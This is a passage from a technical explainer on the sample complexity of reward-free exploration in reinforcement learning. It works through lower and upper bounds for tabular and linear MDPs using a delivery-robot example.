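The rewards in the proof serve to test one candidate at a time. To test whether lift a has the pattern v₁, choose another lift b and one of its candidate patterns v₂, and let arriving on floor s pay

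½ + ⅓ v₁(s) + ⅙ v₂(s).

A lift whose true pattern is v₁ then earns about ½ + α/3 on average. One whose true pattern is v₂ earns about ½ + α/6, and any other lift earns about ½. If v₁ is the right pattern for lift a, then lift a is the best choice, whatever b and v₂ are. If v₁ is wrong, setting v₂ to b's true pattern makes lift b better than lift a. The better lift leads by about α/6 in both cases, though the slight overlap between patterns can reduce this lead to α/12 at worst.

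If the robot's policy loses at most α/24 on such a reward, the robot must therefore take the better lift more than half of the time. An observer who sees the robot's policies for all these rewards can work out every lift's pattern, because its true pattern is the only candidate for which the robot takes that lift more than half of the time in every test.

So the robot's data must contain enough information to identify the patterns. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, sets the minimum. To pick the right one of M equally likely candidates with probability ½, one needs about ½ log M units of information, less a small constant. A single ride supplies very little, because the lift is so close to choosing floors uniformly. The measure that enters Fano's inequality is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lift's probabilities and uniform ones:

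Σ q(s) log(2n q(s)) = Σ (1 + αv(s))/2n × log(1 + αv(s)) ≤ α².

The last step uses log(1 + x) ≤ x and the facts that the v(s) add up to zero and each v(s)² is 1. The robot must therefore ride each lift on the order of (log M)/α² times. Since log M is proportional to n, all A lifts together take on the order of nA/α² rides. For one known errand, the robot would need to estimate only one average per lift, which takes about A/α² rides in total.

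In the lift hall, the robot makes its decision in a single place, and the factor of S comes from the number of states that an action can lead to. Jin and colleagues stress that this is unusual. In most lower bounds, S counts the states that the agent can act from. In the single-reward construction of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, for example, the agent must search many end rooms, but an action in each room has only two possible outcomes.

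### How S becomes S²

Jin and colleagues get the second factor of S by combining both sources of difficulty. The robot starts at the root of a binary tree of corridors, which it can walk through without error. The tree ends in n lift halls, each with its own A lifts and hidden patterns, and all the lifts serve the same 2n floors. Because the halls share floors, the environment has fewer than 4n states, and n is proportional to S.

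The robot knows the corridors in advance, but it must learn the lifts in every hall, because any hall could be the one where the reward is worth collecting. Each reward in this version pays 1 point for reaching one particular hall, then pays according to the floor on which the robot arrives. The probability of reaching each floor is nearly the same whichever lift the robot takes. If α is small enough, the choice of hall and lift changes the expected reward from the floors by at most a quarter of a point, so the point for reaching the right hall matters more. Any policy within ¼ of the best must therefore go to that hall at least half of the time, and it must also choose well among the lifts there.

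Every episode includes exactly one lift ride, and a ride in one hall gives no information about the lifts in another. Each of the n halls requires on the order of nA/α² rides, so the total is on the order of n²A/α² episodes, or S²A/α² in terms of the number of states S.

The factor of H² arises because the robot stays on the floor where it arrives and collects that floor's reward at every remaining step, of which there are at least H/2. A slightly worse choice of lift therefore loses it a little reward at each of those steps. To keep the total loss below ε, the robot must choose the lift with an accuracy on the order of ε/H per step. Setting α to this order turns S²A/α² into S²AH²/ε².

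Jin and colleagues published this result in 2020 as Theorem 4.1. Let C be a universal constant. If A ≥ 2, S ≥ C log₂ A, H ≥ C log₂ S and ε ≤ min(¼, H/48), then for any algorithm that serves every reward to within ε with probability at least ½, there is an MDP in which it needs, on average, on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. The condition on S allows enough different patterns, and the condition on H gives the agent time to walk through the tree. The bound still holds if the agent may choose actions at random or use the whole history of the episode. It also holds for time-homogeneous MDPs, where transitions and rewards are the same at every step, and there it matches the best upper bound.

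### Lifts that change from step to step

For time-inhomogeneous MDPs, the lower bound in Theorem 4.1 is a factor of H below the S²AH³/ε² episodes that RF-Express needs. In *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Yan and colleagues showed that a different algorithm needs the same number of episodes when ε is small. They wrote that the true lower bound was widely conjectured to be a factor of H higher. Ridel and Cohen proved this conjecture in 2026.

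Their proof changes the tree of corridors by letting the robot wait at the entrance for as many steps as it likes. The lifts also change with time, so a lift's pattern at step 9 is unrelated to its pattern at step 8. Since the walk to the lift halls always takes the same number of steps, the robot's departure time determines which version of the lifts it will find. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues used the same device, a lobby where the agent can wait, for a single known reward.

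A reward can now single out one hall at one time. It gives a point for every step the robot waits until the designated departure, a point for leaving at that step, and a point for standing in the right hall when the robot is due there. The floors give points only after that, so the robot gains nothing by arriving early. If it leaves at the wrong time or walks to the wrong hall, it loses at least one point, which is more than any choice of lift could make up for. A near-optimal policy must therefore arrive at the right time and choose the lift that is best at that time.

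The designated departure can fall at any of the first H/4 steps, which leaves most of the episode for collecting the floor's reward. Each episode still includes only one lift ride, so the robot learns about one hall at one departure time. The environment therefore contains H/4 separate copies of the problem from Theorem 4.1, and each copy needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, for a total on the order of S²AH³/ε². The copies add no states, because the robot uses the same halls and floors at different times.

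Ridel and Cohen's conditions are close to those of Theorem 4.1, with ε at most 1/5 instead of 1/4. The statement has two small errors. It requires A ≥ C log₂ S where the argument needs H ≥ C log₂ S, and it allows two actions although the entrance needs three, one for waiting and one for each branch of the tree. In September 2026, Chen and Zhang reworked the construction with a separate waiting state, so that two actions are enough, and obtained the same rate.

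### A price of S

These lower bounds establish that the sample complexity of reward-free exploration in tabular MDPs is S times that of single-reward learning in the same setting, up to logarithmic factors. This holds whether or not the transitions can change from step to step.

| Transitions | One known reward | Every reward | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| same at every step | SAH²/ε² | S²AH²/ε² | S |
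| may differ by step | SAH³/ε² | S²AH³/ε² | S |

The ratio between the two sample counts does not depend on the horizon H. Time-dependent transitions give the agent H times as much to learn, whether it is learning for one reward or for all of them.

The permitted failure probability δ also affects the comparison. The lower bound that Zhang, Du and Ji list for time-homogeneous MDPs, with the total reward capped at 1, is

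(SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

The log(1/δ) term inside the brackets is needed for confidence even with a single reward, and the S term is added to serve every reward. Dividing the reward-free rate by the single-reward rate, SA log(1/δ)/ε², gives a ratio of 1 + S/log(1/δ). At ordinary confidence levels, this ratio is S up to a logarithmic factor. The extra factor would disappear only if δ were about e^(−S) or smaller, which for the robot's 24 locations is a failure probability of about one in 26 billion.

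### What the lower bounds assume

The extra factor of S is a worst case that arises in an unusual environment. In the lift halls, every action can lead to about half of all states with nearly equal probability. In an ordinary building, a move ends in one of a few neighbouring places, which corresponds to k = 3 or 4 in the single-lift example. The lower bounds do not show that the robot would need 24 times as many samples there.

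The proof by Jin and colleagues also requires a large environment. The packing needs n to be about 2,000 to contain enough patterns, which means roughly 8,000 states. A more efficient packing could probably reduce this number, but the current proof does not cover a building with 24 locations.

Similarly, Theorem 4.1 allows an accuracy ε of up to ¼, but its proof appears to need a much smaller ε. The lift halls require α to be 48ε/H, and the argument that the robot must go to the right hall requires α to be at most 1/(8H), so ε can be at most 1/384. Ridel and Cohen rely on the same theorem, and Chen and Zhang explicitly assume that ε is at most 1/192. For the robot, that would mean losing no more than about 0.005 points out of 20. The rates are unaffected, but at coarser accuracies, such as the robot's 0.5 points, these proofs do not show that the factor of S is unavoidable.

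The proofs also require a very large number of rewards. The observer identifies the patterns by testing every candidate for every lift, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with S. If the agent had to serve only a few of these rewards, the observer would learn too little from the agent's policies for the argument to work. Jin and colleagues therefore left open whether their bound would still hold if the agent had to serve only a smaller set of rewards, fixed in advance.

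Chen and Zhang's version of the proof answers much of this question for time-inhomogeneous MDPs. They consider a list of M rewards, where M is at least a certain polynomial in S, A and H, and let the agent see the whole list before it starts exploring. It still needs on the order of

SAH³ × min(S, log M) / ε²

episodes. Shorter lists can cost much less, but once log M reaches S, the full factor of S is back, even though nothing about the rewards is secret. The rewards in the proof do not depend on the hidden patterns, so knowing them in advance gives the agent no clue about the lifts. What makes reward-free exploration expensive in these environments is the number of different rewards that the same data must serve. An environment with 24 states would reach log M = S with a list of about 26 billion errands.

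## How does the price depend on which rewards must be served?

A delivery robot would have far fewer than 26 billion errands. For a list of thirty, or even a million, the lower bounds allow the number of episodes to increase by much less than a factor of S, and theorists have found algorithms that achieve most of this possible saving. Their bounds on the number of episodes grow with the logarithm of the number of rewards and level off once that logarithm is near S. If the agent cannot see the list while it explores, however, the full saving has been proved only at very fine accuracies.

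### Counting errands

The faulty lift with 100 floors shows where the logarithm comes from. If the robot must judge one errand to within ε = 0.05, with a failure probability of δ = 0.05, it needs about 600 rides. For N errands, it can divide the permitted failure probability equally among them and treat each one as a single errand with failure probability δ/N. By a union bound, which adds up the separate chances of failure, the robot needs

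m = log(N/δ) / (2ε²) = (log N + log(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

rides. Thirty errands take about 1,280 rides and a million take about 3,360. Each doubling of the list adds only about 140.

The growth stops at about 14,500 rides, which are enough for every possible reward on this lift.

For a whole MDP, counting value functions gives a much lower upper bound than counting reward functions. Zhang and colleagues derived a bound for unlimited rewards by dividing the space of reward functions into small cells and serving one reward per cell. A reward function consists of HSA numbers, so the logarithm of the number of cells is proportional to HSA, which is 1,920 for the robot. But rewards affect how an agent uses the transition probabilities only through the values of the possible next states, and there are S of those values, or 24 for the robot.

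### Why high confidence lowers the price

The same sum appears in the bounds for whole environments. In full, the bound for RF-UCRL, the algorithm of Kaufmann and colleagues, is

(SAH⁴/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

RF-Express needs H times fewer episodes, with the same factor of log(1/δ) + S. Ménard and colleagues compare it with BPI-UCBVI, an algorithm for a single known reward that needs SAH³ log(1/δ)/ε² episodes when ε is small. RF-Express therefore needs about 1 + S/log(1/δ) times as many episodes as BPI-UCBVI, the same ratio as in the time-homogeneous case.

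Suppose the staff lower δ, the robot's permitted failure probability, from one in twenty to one in a million. Then log(1/δ) rises from 3.0 to 13.8, so a robot with one known errand needs 4.6 times as many episodes. For a robot that must be ready for every errand, the bracket rises only from 27 to 37.8, a factor of 1.4. The table shows how many episodes the robot needs if the bracket for N rewards is log(1/δ) plus the smaller of log N and S.

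| Rewards to be served | Price at δ = 1 in 20 | Price at δ = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 million | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| every reward | 9.0 | 2.7 |

These figures leave out constants and smaller logarithms. The exact formula for RF-UCRL, for example, multiplies S by another logarithm that grows with the number of visits, so its true figure would be higher.

Kaufmann and colleagues asked whether reward-free and single-reward learning have the same sample complexity when δ is tiny, but they could not answer because their upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of H. The two are now known to match for time-inhomogeneous MDPs, because as δ shrinks, the RF-Express bound approaches SAH³ log(1/δ)/ε², which is also the lower bound that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved for one known reward.

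The comparison depends on using a good single-reward method. One common method runs an algorithm designed to collect reward while learning, such as UCBVI, and then returns one of its past policies at random. This keeps the average shortfall small, but the random draw may still pick a bad policy. To make the chance of a shortfall above ε at most δ, the standard argument requires an average shortfall of at most δε. The average shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of episodes, so the bound on the number of episodes grows as 1/δ². When δ is one in a million, this factor is a trillion, and reward-free exploration would appear to need far fewer episodes than learning a single task. Kaufmann and colleagues note that choosing the policy differently reduces this dependence to log²(1/δ). BPI-UCBVI reduces it to log(1/δ) by using its own data to determine when it can stop.

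### An early algorithm and an error in its proof

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues took up the question of limited lists, which Jin and colleagues had left open, with an algorithm called UCBZERO. It is a form of Q-learning, a method that stores one number Q for each state, action and step, as an estimate of the reward still to come, and adjusts it after every visit. UCBZERO sets all rewards to zero, so that only an exploration bonus is left to collect. After the n-th visit to a combination of state, action and step, the update is

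Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ V(s′) + 2b ],

where α = (H + 1)/(H + n), V(s′) is the largest Q at the next state, capped at H, and the bonus b shrinks as √(H³/n), apart from logarithms. Every Q starts at H, and the agent always takes the action with the largest Q. Like RF-UCRL, it therefore heads for combinations it has rarely tried. It never estimates transition probabilities, so the robot would store 1,920 numbers instead of 46,080.

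When the tasks arrive, the agent replays its records for each one, adding that task's rewards and using half the bonus. It then returns a policy chosen at random from those produced during the replay. Zhang and colleagues' central lemma is that the error for any task is at most the corresponding Q in the run without rewards, so exploring until the Qs are small is enough for every task. From this they derived a bound of SAH⁵ log N/ε² episodes for N tasks. When N is small, this matches the rate of the same kind of Q-learning with a single known reward, which led them to suggest that exploiting a known reward may not speed up learning at all.

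*Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) points out an error in the proof of the lemma. The proof assumes that random errors in the recorded transitions average out when weighted by the values of the agent's current policy. They would if those values were fixed in advance, but the agent computed the policy from the same transitions, so the values can be high exactly where the data are misleading. The same can happen when an adversary chooses the reward.

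Wu and colleagues note that covering all possible value functions would repair the proof, but this brings back the factor of S, for a total of S²AH⁵ log N/ε². That is more than RF-Express needs to serve every reward. The original figure still appears in the comparison tables of Li and colleagues and of Ridel and Cohen.

Other algorithms still achieve logarithmic growth in N. Wu and colleagues' method needs SAH⁴ log N/ε² episodes for time-inhomogeneous MDPs when ε is sufficiently small. Like UCBZERO, it explores with zero reward and a bonus, but it also estimates the transition probabilities. Its bonus includes an extra term, H²S/(2n), to cover the dependence between policy and data. This term shrinks as 1/n, while the main part of the bonus shrinks only as 1/√n. After enough visits the extra term is negligible, so it adds no further factor of S to the leading rate.

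### Matching the rate for a single reward

Li and colleagues removed the last excess factor of H in 2023. For a list of rewards whose length is polynomial in S, A and H, their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, if ε is small enough. This is the optimal rate for one known reward, so at such accuracies a short list takes as many episodes as a single reward, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

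Their agent first learns how often different policies would visit each part of the environment, working forwards through the episode one step at a time. Once it can predict where any policy will be at step h, it chooses a mixture of policies that covers that step well, runs it, and uses the recorded transitions to make predictions for step h + 1. When it has predictions for all H steps, it computes one exploration policy by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the visit probabilities, the objective that Ridel and Cohen later optimised more efficiently. It follows this policy for K episodes before receiving the rewards.

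The planner, like Ridel and Cohen's, penalises actions with little data. The loss therefore depends only on uncertainty about the best policy for the given reward, which was fixed before the agent collected any data. Li and colleagues also subsample the records to make the estimated values for one step independent of the estimated transitions into it. This avoids the dependence that undermined the UCBZERO proof.

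A short calculation gives the rate. Let p be the probability that the best policy takes a given action in a given state at a given step, and μ the probability that the exploration policy does. The exploration data then contain about Kμ visits to that combination. If Var is the variance of the next state's value and L = log(N/δ), then, up to constants and smaller terms, the loss is at most

Σ p √(Var × L/(Kμ)) ≤ √(L/K) × √(Σ p/μ) × √(Σ p Var) ≤ √(L/K) × √(SAH) × H.

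The sums run over all SAH combinations. The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second uses two facts from the analysis of reward-free exploration: a good exploration policy keeps the sum of the ratios p/μ to about SAH, and the variances over an episode add up to at most about H². The loss falls to ε when

K = SAH³ L/ε².

The set of rewards affects the sample bound only through L. For one reward, L is log(1/δ), and for N rewards it is log N + log(1/δ). For all possible rewards at once, L must be about S + log(1/δ), which gives Li and colleagues' reward-free bound of S²AH³/ε².

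### At what accuracy is the saving proved?

The calculation assumes the agent already has its exploration policy. Finding that policy adds a burn-in term to the sample count, which can be by far the larger part of the total at ordinary accuracies.

In Li and colleagues' algorithm, the agent treats a combination of state and action as unexplored until it has visited that combination on the order of S³A³H³ times, or about seven billion times for the robot. Under the conditions of their theorem, the search takes on the order of S⁴A⁴H⁷/ε episodes, although Ridel and Cohen's table lists H⁶ instead of H⁷. This number of episodes is smaller than the main term only if ε is below about 1/(S³A³H⁴), which for the robot means planning to within seven trillionths of a point out of 20.

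Ridel and Cohen's search needs fewer episodes, S²AH⁴/ε, which raises the threshold to 1/(SH). They write that this makes reward-agnostic exploration practical even at moderate accuracies. For the robot, the threshold is still only about 0.002 points. At ε = 0.5, the main term is about 3.1 million episodes and the search term is about 737 million, about 240 times as many.

Ridel and Cohen's bound is lower than that of RF-Express only when ε is below 1/H, which is 0.05 points here. Going by these rates, a robot with thirty hidden errands and a tolerance of half a point would therefore do better to use RF-Express and prepare for every possible errand, which takes about 74 million. Together, the two results give a proven sample requirement for a short hidden list that is a multiple of the requirement for a single known reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that multiple is about 1 when ε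 is below 1/(SH), SHε when ε is between 1/(SH) and 1/H, and S when ε is above 1/H.

This dependence on accuracy may only reflect the methods used so far, since no lower bound shows that a short hidden list requires more episodes than one known reward at coarse accuracies. The dependence disappears if the agent can read the list before it explores. For that case, Chen and Zhang gave an algorithm in September 2026 that needs SAH³ log N/ε² episodes with no burn-in. With thirty errands and ε = 0.5, that is about 10 million episodes, roughly 3.4 times the rate for one errand instead of 30 times. They left open whether an agent that cannot see the list can also avoid burn-in.

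The table lists the bounds for N rewards in time-inhomogeneous MDPs, without constants and other logarithms.

| Result | Episodes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2020), as published | SAH⁵ log N/ε² | proof contains an error |
| The same, with Wu and colleagues' repair | S²AH⁵ log N/ε² | none on ε |
| Wu and colleagues (2020) | SAH⁴ log N/ε² | ε sufficiently small |
| Li and colleagues (2023) | SAH³/ε² + S⁴A⁴H⁷/ε | N polynomial in S, A and H; first term dominates below 1/(S³A³H⁴) |
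| Ridel and Cohen (2026) | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε | N polynomial in S, A and H; first term dominates below 1/(SH) |
| Chen and Zhang (2026) | SAH³ log N/ε² | agent sees the list before exploring |

### Rewards that the agent must estimate

In the setting of Zhang and colleagues, where the agent sees only noisy samples of each reward, the number of episodes needed keeps growing with log N.

Suppose the robot has tried a move 20 times, and for each of many tasks the move earns 1 point with probability ½. For any single task, the chance that the move earned the point every time is about one in a million. Among a million tasks, the move will probably have a perfect score on at least one, and the robot will overrate it for that task. With more tasks, the robot needs more trials to rule out such coincidences. Knowing the building perfectly would not help, because each task's rewards have their own noise.

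Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of SAH² log N/ε² episodes for N tasks. In their construction, the agent knows all the transition probabilities, and every action leads to each state with the same probability, so the agent can't influence where it goes. It only chooses among A actions in each of S states at each of H steps, and one action yields a reward slightly more often than the others. Finding that action takes on the order of A(H/ε)² trials for one task, and log N times as many for N tasks. There are SH such choices and each episode provides H trials, so the agent needs on the order of SH × AH² log N/ε² ÷ H = SAH² log N/ε² episodes.

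For realistic lists, estimating the rewards adds relatively few episodes. If an agent has data with good coverage, the calculation used for Li and colleagues' algorithm suggests that it adds about SAH² log N/ε², because the noise in a single step's reward is much smaller than the variation in the value of the next state. Learning the transitions for every reward takes S²AH³/ε² episodes. Estimating the rewards would take more than that only if log N exceeded SH, which for the robot means more than e⁴⁸⁰ tasks.

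Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the lower bound does not apply when the agent receives the reward functions themselves, but they left open whether the number of rewards still matters in that case. Chen and Zhang's lower bound, which grows with the smaller of S and log N, shows that it does when the list of rewards is long enough.

### Mixtures of known objectives

A list can also overstate how varied the rewards are. If the staff write down the same errand a thousand times with tiny changes, the union bound counts a thousand rewards, though the robot learns nothing more by preparing for all of them. Wu and colleagues studied a common case in which the rewards are infinitely many but closely related. There are d fixed objectives, and a customer chooses how much weight each one gets. In their example, passengers in a self-driving car differ in how they weigh a steady ride against fast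 acceleration. Formally, the reward is

r = w₁r₁ + … + w_d r_d,

where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1. An adversary may choose them after the exploration ends.

For time-homogeneous MDPs and sufficiently small ε, Wu and colleagues' algorithm serves all such mixtures after

min(d, S) × SAH³/ε²

episodes. The factor d comes from counting again. For example, the robot's objectives might be speed, quiet and battery life. If each weight is a multiple of 1 per cent, there are 5,151 possible mixtures, with a logarithm of 8.5. Replacing any other mixture by the nearest of these changes the total reward of a 20-step run by less than 0.15 points. A grid ten times finer has about half a million mixtures, but its logarithm is only 13.1. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so its logarithm grows in proportion to d. The objectives need not be combined by a weighted sum: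 the same argument works for any formula in which a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the reward.

Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound of min(d, S) × SAH²/ε², so their rate is optimal except for a factor of H. They adapted the lift halls of Jin and colleagues, where each reward gives a point for reaching one particular hall. The adapted proof does not need a separate objective for each hall. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d, so mixtures of relatively few objectives can single out any one of many halls. When there are fewer objectives than halls, the proof as written requires d to be at least about 51,000 times the logarithm of the number of halls, so it does not cover an agent with three objectives.

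Serving every weighted combination of a list of rewards takes more samples than serving only the rewards on the list. If the robot must serve thirty listed errands one at a time, the number of samples grows with log 30, or about 3.4. If it must also serve every weighted combination of them, the number grows with the smaller of 30 and S, the number of locations. With 24 locations, this is 24, the same as for serving every possible reward. Chen and Zhang list as an open question whether other kinds of shared structure among rewards can reduce the number of samples in a similar way.

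### What may be decided after exploration

Because the union bound covers all N rewards at once, the staff may read the robot's records and then pick the errand on which it will do worst, as long as they wrote the list of errands without using the data. They may also choose the weights in a mixture after reading the records, if the objectives themselves were fixed beforehand.

A reward can depend on the data without hostile intent. Suppose an engineer sees the robot cut corners near the kitchen and increases the weight on staying out of it. The result is a new mixture of old objectives, which the bound of Wu and colleagues covers. But if the engineer notices an odd habit on the basement stairs and writes a new penalty for it, the reward function itself depends on the data. A guarantee for a fixed list of rewards then no longer applies, even though there is only one new reward. Unless the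 engineer can describe in advance a limited family of penalties to choose from, the engineer needs the guarantee for every reward.

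## Does the price disappear when the dynamics are linear in known features?

In tabular MDPs, exploring for every reward takes S times as many episodes as learning for one known reward. This factor disappears in linear MDPs, a class of environments in which a known list of features determines how every action behaves. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues proved in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) that, up to factors of the horizon H, both tasks take a number of episodes proportional to d² in the worst case, where d is now the number of features. The factor disappears as much because learning for one reward already takes many episodes in these environments as because of any saving in reward-free exploration.

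### Why the number of states stops being useful

Suppose the delivery robot must also track its battery level and which of 30 parcels it has delivered. Combining 24 locations, 100 battery levels and 2³⁰ possible delivery records gives about 2.6 trillion states. For one known errand and ε = 0.5, the rate SAH³/ε² comes to about 3 × 10¹⁷ episodes. At one episode per second, that would take about ten billion years, and serving every errand would take 2.6 trillion times as long. With a continuous battery gauge, S would be infinite and the bounds would be useless.

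Tabular bounds are this large because experience in one state gives no information about any other. But a robot with 57 per cent of its battery left moves much like one with 58 per cent. To exploit such similarities, theorists describe each state-action pair by a vector of d numbers, its features. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that the sample complexity can then depend on d instead of the size of the state and action space.

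### What makes an MDP linear

Suppose the robot works on a campus with a million delivery points. After each move, one of three shuttles picks it up and drops it at a point drawn from that shuttle's own distribution. The robot doesn't know these distributions, but it does know the probability of each shuttle coming, given its location and move. Signalling at the north gate, for example, brings the red shuttle with probability 0.7, the blue one with 0.2 and the green one with 0.1.

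These three probabilities are the features of signalling at the north gate, written φ(s, a) = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The chance of ending up at point s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = 0.7 μ_red(s′) + 0.2 μ_blue(s′) + 0.1 μ_green(s′),

where μ_red(s′) is the chance that the red shuttle drops the robot at s′. With four moves, the campus has four million combinations of location and move, but all of them mix the same three unknown distributions.

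In general, an MDP is linear if there is a known feature vector φ(s, a) of dimension d such that, at every step h,

Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μₕ(s′)⟩ and rₕ(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩.

The angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. The agent is given φ but not μₕ, and in reward-free exploration it is given the reward vector θₕ only after exploring. The feature vector must have length at most 1, though its entries need not be probabilities, and μₕ and θₕ are also bounded in size.

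Even with three features, μₕ consists of three million unknown numbers at each step, too many for the robot to estimate. But the Bellman recursion needs only the average value of the next state. For any value function V, this average is

Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩, with w = Σ μ(s′) V(s′).

On the campus, w has one entry for each of the red, blue and green shuttles, equal to the average value of the places where that shuttle drops the robot. The robot can estimate these entries by linear regression from all its trips, wherever they began.

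*Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) criticises the linear MDP model for overlooking where the features come from, since it is difficult to compress everything relevant about a state and action into a few numbers. The assumption that transitions are linear also matters. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that reward-free exploration can take exponentially many episodes when the best achievable values are linear but the transitions are not.

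### Which rewards count as "every reward"

In a linear MDP, reward-free exploration only has to work for rewards that are linear in the features. On the campus, such a reward can depend on the location and the move only through the three shuttle probabilities. An errand that rewards arriving at one particular delivery point generally does not have this form.

Wagenmaker and colleagues note that their method also handles nonlinear rewards with little modification, if the agent can look up the reward for any state and action. But no method can handle all nonlinear rewards at once with a number of samples that depends only on d. A shuttle with a million possible drop-off points is like the faulty lift with a million floors, so the robot would need on the order of a million times 1/ε² trips on it, even though d is only 3. Linear rewards prevent this because they restrict the possible value functions.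 A delivery point's known features and a short list of numbers then determine its value, so the staff cannot single out points that the robot has missed.

### Using uncertainty as the reward

The first reward-free algorithm for linear MDPs, by Wang and colleagues, measures how much the agent knows about each direction in feature space. Let Λ be the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all past visits at a given step. The uncertainty about an action with features φ is

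U(φ) = √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ).

In a tabular MDP, this uncertainty is 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. In a linear MDP, it also depends on how often the agent has taken related actions. Suppose the robot has made 99 trips on which the red shuttle was certain to come, and no others. Its uncertainty is 0.1 for another such trip and 1 for a trip on which the blue shuttle is certain to come. For an action that brings either shuttle with equal probability, the uncertainty is about 0.5, almost all of it due to the blue shuttle.

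With high probability, the regression's error for an action is at most βU(φ), where β is on the order of dH. The agent's artificial reward is this error bound divided by H, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The agent then runs a version of LSVI-UCB, an algorithm for learning a single reward in linear MDPs, which adds the error bound again as an exploration bonus. Like RF-UCRL in the tabular case, the agent seeks out states and actions where its predictions are poor.

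The number of episodes follows from a limit on the agent's total uncertainty across its visits. Over K visits, the squared uncertainties at each visit add up to at most about 2d log K, because every visit lowers the uncertainty in its direction and there are only d directions. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the uncertainties add up to at most about √(dK) per step. Multiplying by β and adding up the H steps gives dH × H × √(dK) = √(d³H⁴K). Wang and colleagues show that the best achievable artificial reward, summed over the K episodes, is at most of this order, so its average is at most of order √(d³H⁴/K).

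Uncertainty never increases as data accumulate. After the last episode, therefore, no policy can collect more than this average. Multiplying by H to undo the earlier division gives a limit of √(d³H⁶/K) on the total error bound along any policy. The loss from planning with the data is of the same order, and it falls to ε when

K = d³H⁶/ε².

In *Provably Efficient Reward-Agnostic Navigation with Linear Value Iteration*, Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) lowered this to d³H⁵/ε² for a slightly larger class of MDPs. Neither paper included a lower bound for linear MDPs, so it was unclear whether the third factor of d was necessary.

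### Less data for directions that are hard to reach

Wagenmaker and colleagues removed that factor in 2022. Their algorithm, RFLIN, explores each step of the episode separately. For each step, it sorts directions in feature space into levels by how hard they are to reach. No policy can reach a direction in level i with probability above 2^(1−i), so the limit is 1 for the first level, ½ for the second and about one in a thousand for the eleventh.

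The agent finds these levels as it explores. It starts with the whole feature space and uses an artificial reward that is high for directions whose uncertainty is above a chosen tolerance. After a set number of episodes, the directions with uncertainty below the tolerance form the first level. The agent removes them and explores the rest for longer, with a looser tolerance, to find the second level, then repeats the process for later levels.

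The directions that remain uncertain after each round must be hard to reach. If some policy could still reach them often, a good learning algorithm would have found a similar policy and collected a lot of artificial reward. But every visit reduces the uncertainty, so the agent can collect only about (2d/γ²) log K in total, where γ is the tolerance. With enough episodes, the reward from such a policy would exceed this limit, which is a contradiction. As in the tabular algorithm of Jin and colleagues, the learner's shortfall must shrink with the value of the best policy. Otherwise, the bound would grow to about d⁴H⁸/ε².

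Once the reward arrives, the agent plans by least squares, working backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits a linear function of the features to the recorded rewards plus the estimated values of the states that followed. It adds the error bound βU(φ), caps the result at H, and picks the action with the highest total.

The loss of the resulting policy is at most 2β times the uncertainty it encounters on average, summed over the steps. To keep this below ε, Wagenmaker and colleagues set the tolerance for level i to

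γᵢ = 2^i ε / (8HLβ),

where L is the number of levels, about log₂(4βH/ε). The tolerance doubles from one level to the next while the probability of getting there halves, so each level at each step contributes at most

2β × γᵢ × 2^(1−i) = ε/(2HL).

There are HL such contributions, which add up to ε/2. Any directions left over after the last level have uncertainty at most 1, and no policy reaches them with probability above ε/(4βH) at any step. Over H steps, they contribute at most 2β × H × ε/(4βH) = ε/2, so the total is at most ε.

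Collecting the data for level i takes on the order of 2^i × d/γᵢ² episodes, since there are d directions, each needs about 1/γᵢ² visits, and a visit may take 2^i episodes. The eleventh level's tolerance is about a thousand times looser than the first's, so it needs about a million times fewer visits. Each visit takes about a thousand times as many episodes, so the eleventh level needs about a thousandth as many episodes as the first. The first few levels therefore account for most of the episodes. If all levels had the same tolerance, the last one would account for most of them, and the total would grow as 1/ε³, as it does for R-MAX.

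Adding up the levels gives about dH²β²/ε² episodes for each step. The size of β now matters, and RFLIN has a smaller β than Wang and colleagues' algorithm. The error bound must hold for every value function that the agent might compute for the next step. In the older algorithm, such a function depends on d regression weights and on the matrix Λ, which has about d² entries, and the logarithm of the number of possibilities is on the order of d². Because RFLIN collects the data for each step separately, its proof can treat the next step's Λ as fixed. Only the d weights remain, which reduces β from dH to √d × H. Each step then takes d²H⁴/ε² episodes, and all H steps together take

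d²H⁵/ε².

This covers any number of linear rewards at once. The full bound also contains a burn-in term of d^4.5 × H⁶/ε, which is larger than the main term unless ε is below about 1/(d^2.5 × H). With ten features and 20 steps, that threshold is about 0.00016 points, and at ε = 0.5 the burn-in term is about 3,000 times the main term.

### Why one known reward already costs d²

Knowing the reward reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of S in tabular MDPs, but Wagenmaker and colleagues showed that no comparable reduction in the dependence on d is possible for linear MDPs in general. Their proof uses a linear bandit, a problem in which the agent repeats a single decision many times.

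Imagine a control panel with d = 100 dials. The agent chooses a setting φ, which can be any vector of length 1, and then sees the result of a coin toss that comes up heads with probability

½ + ⟨θ, φ⟩.

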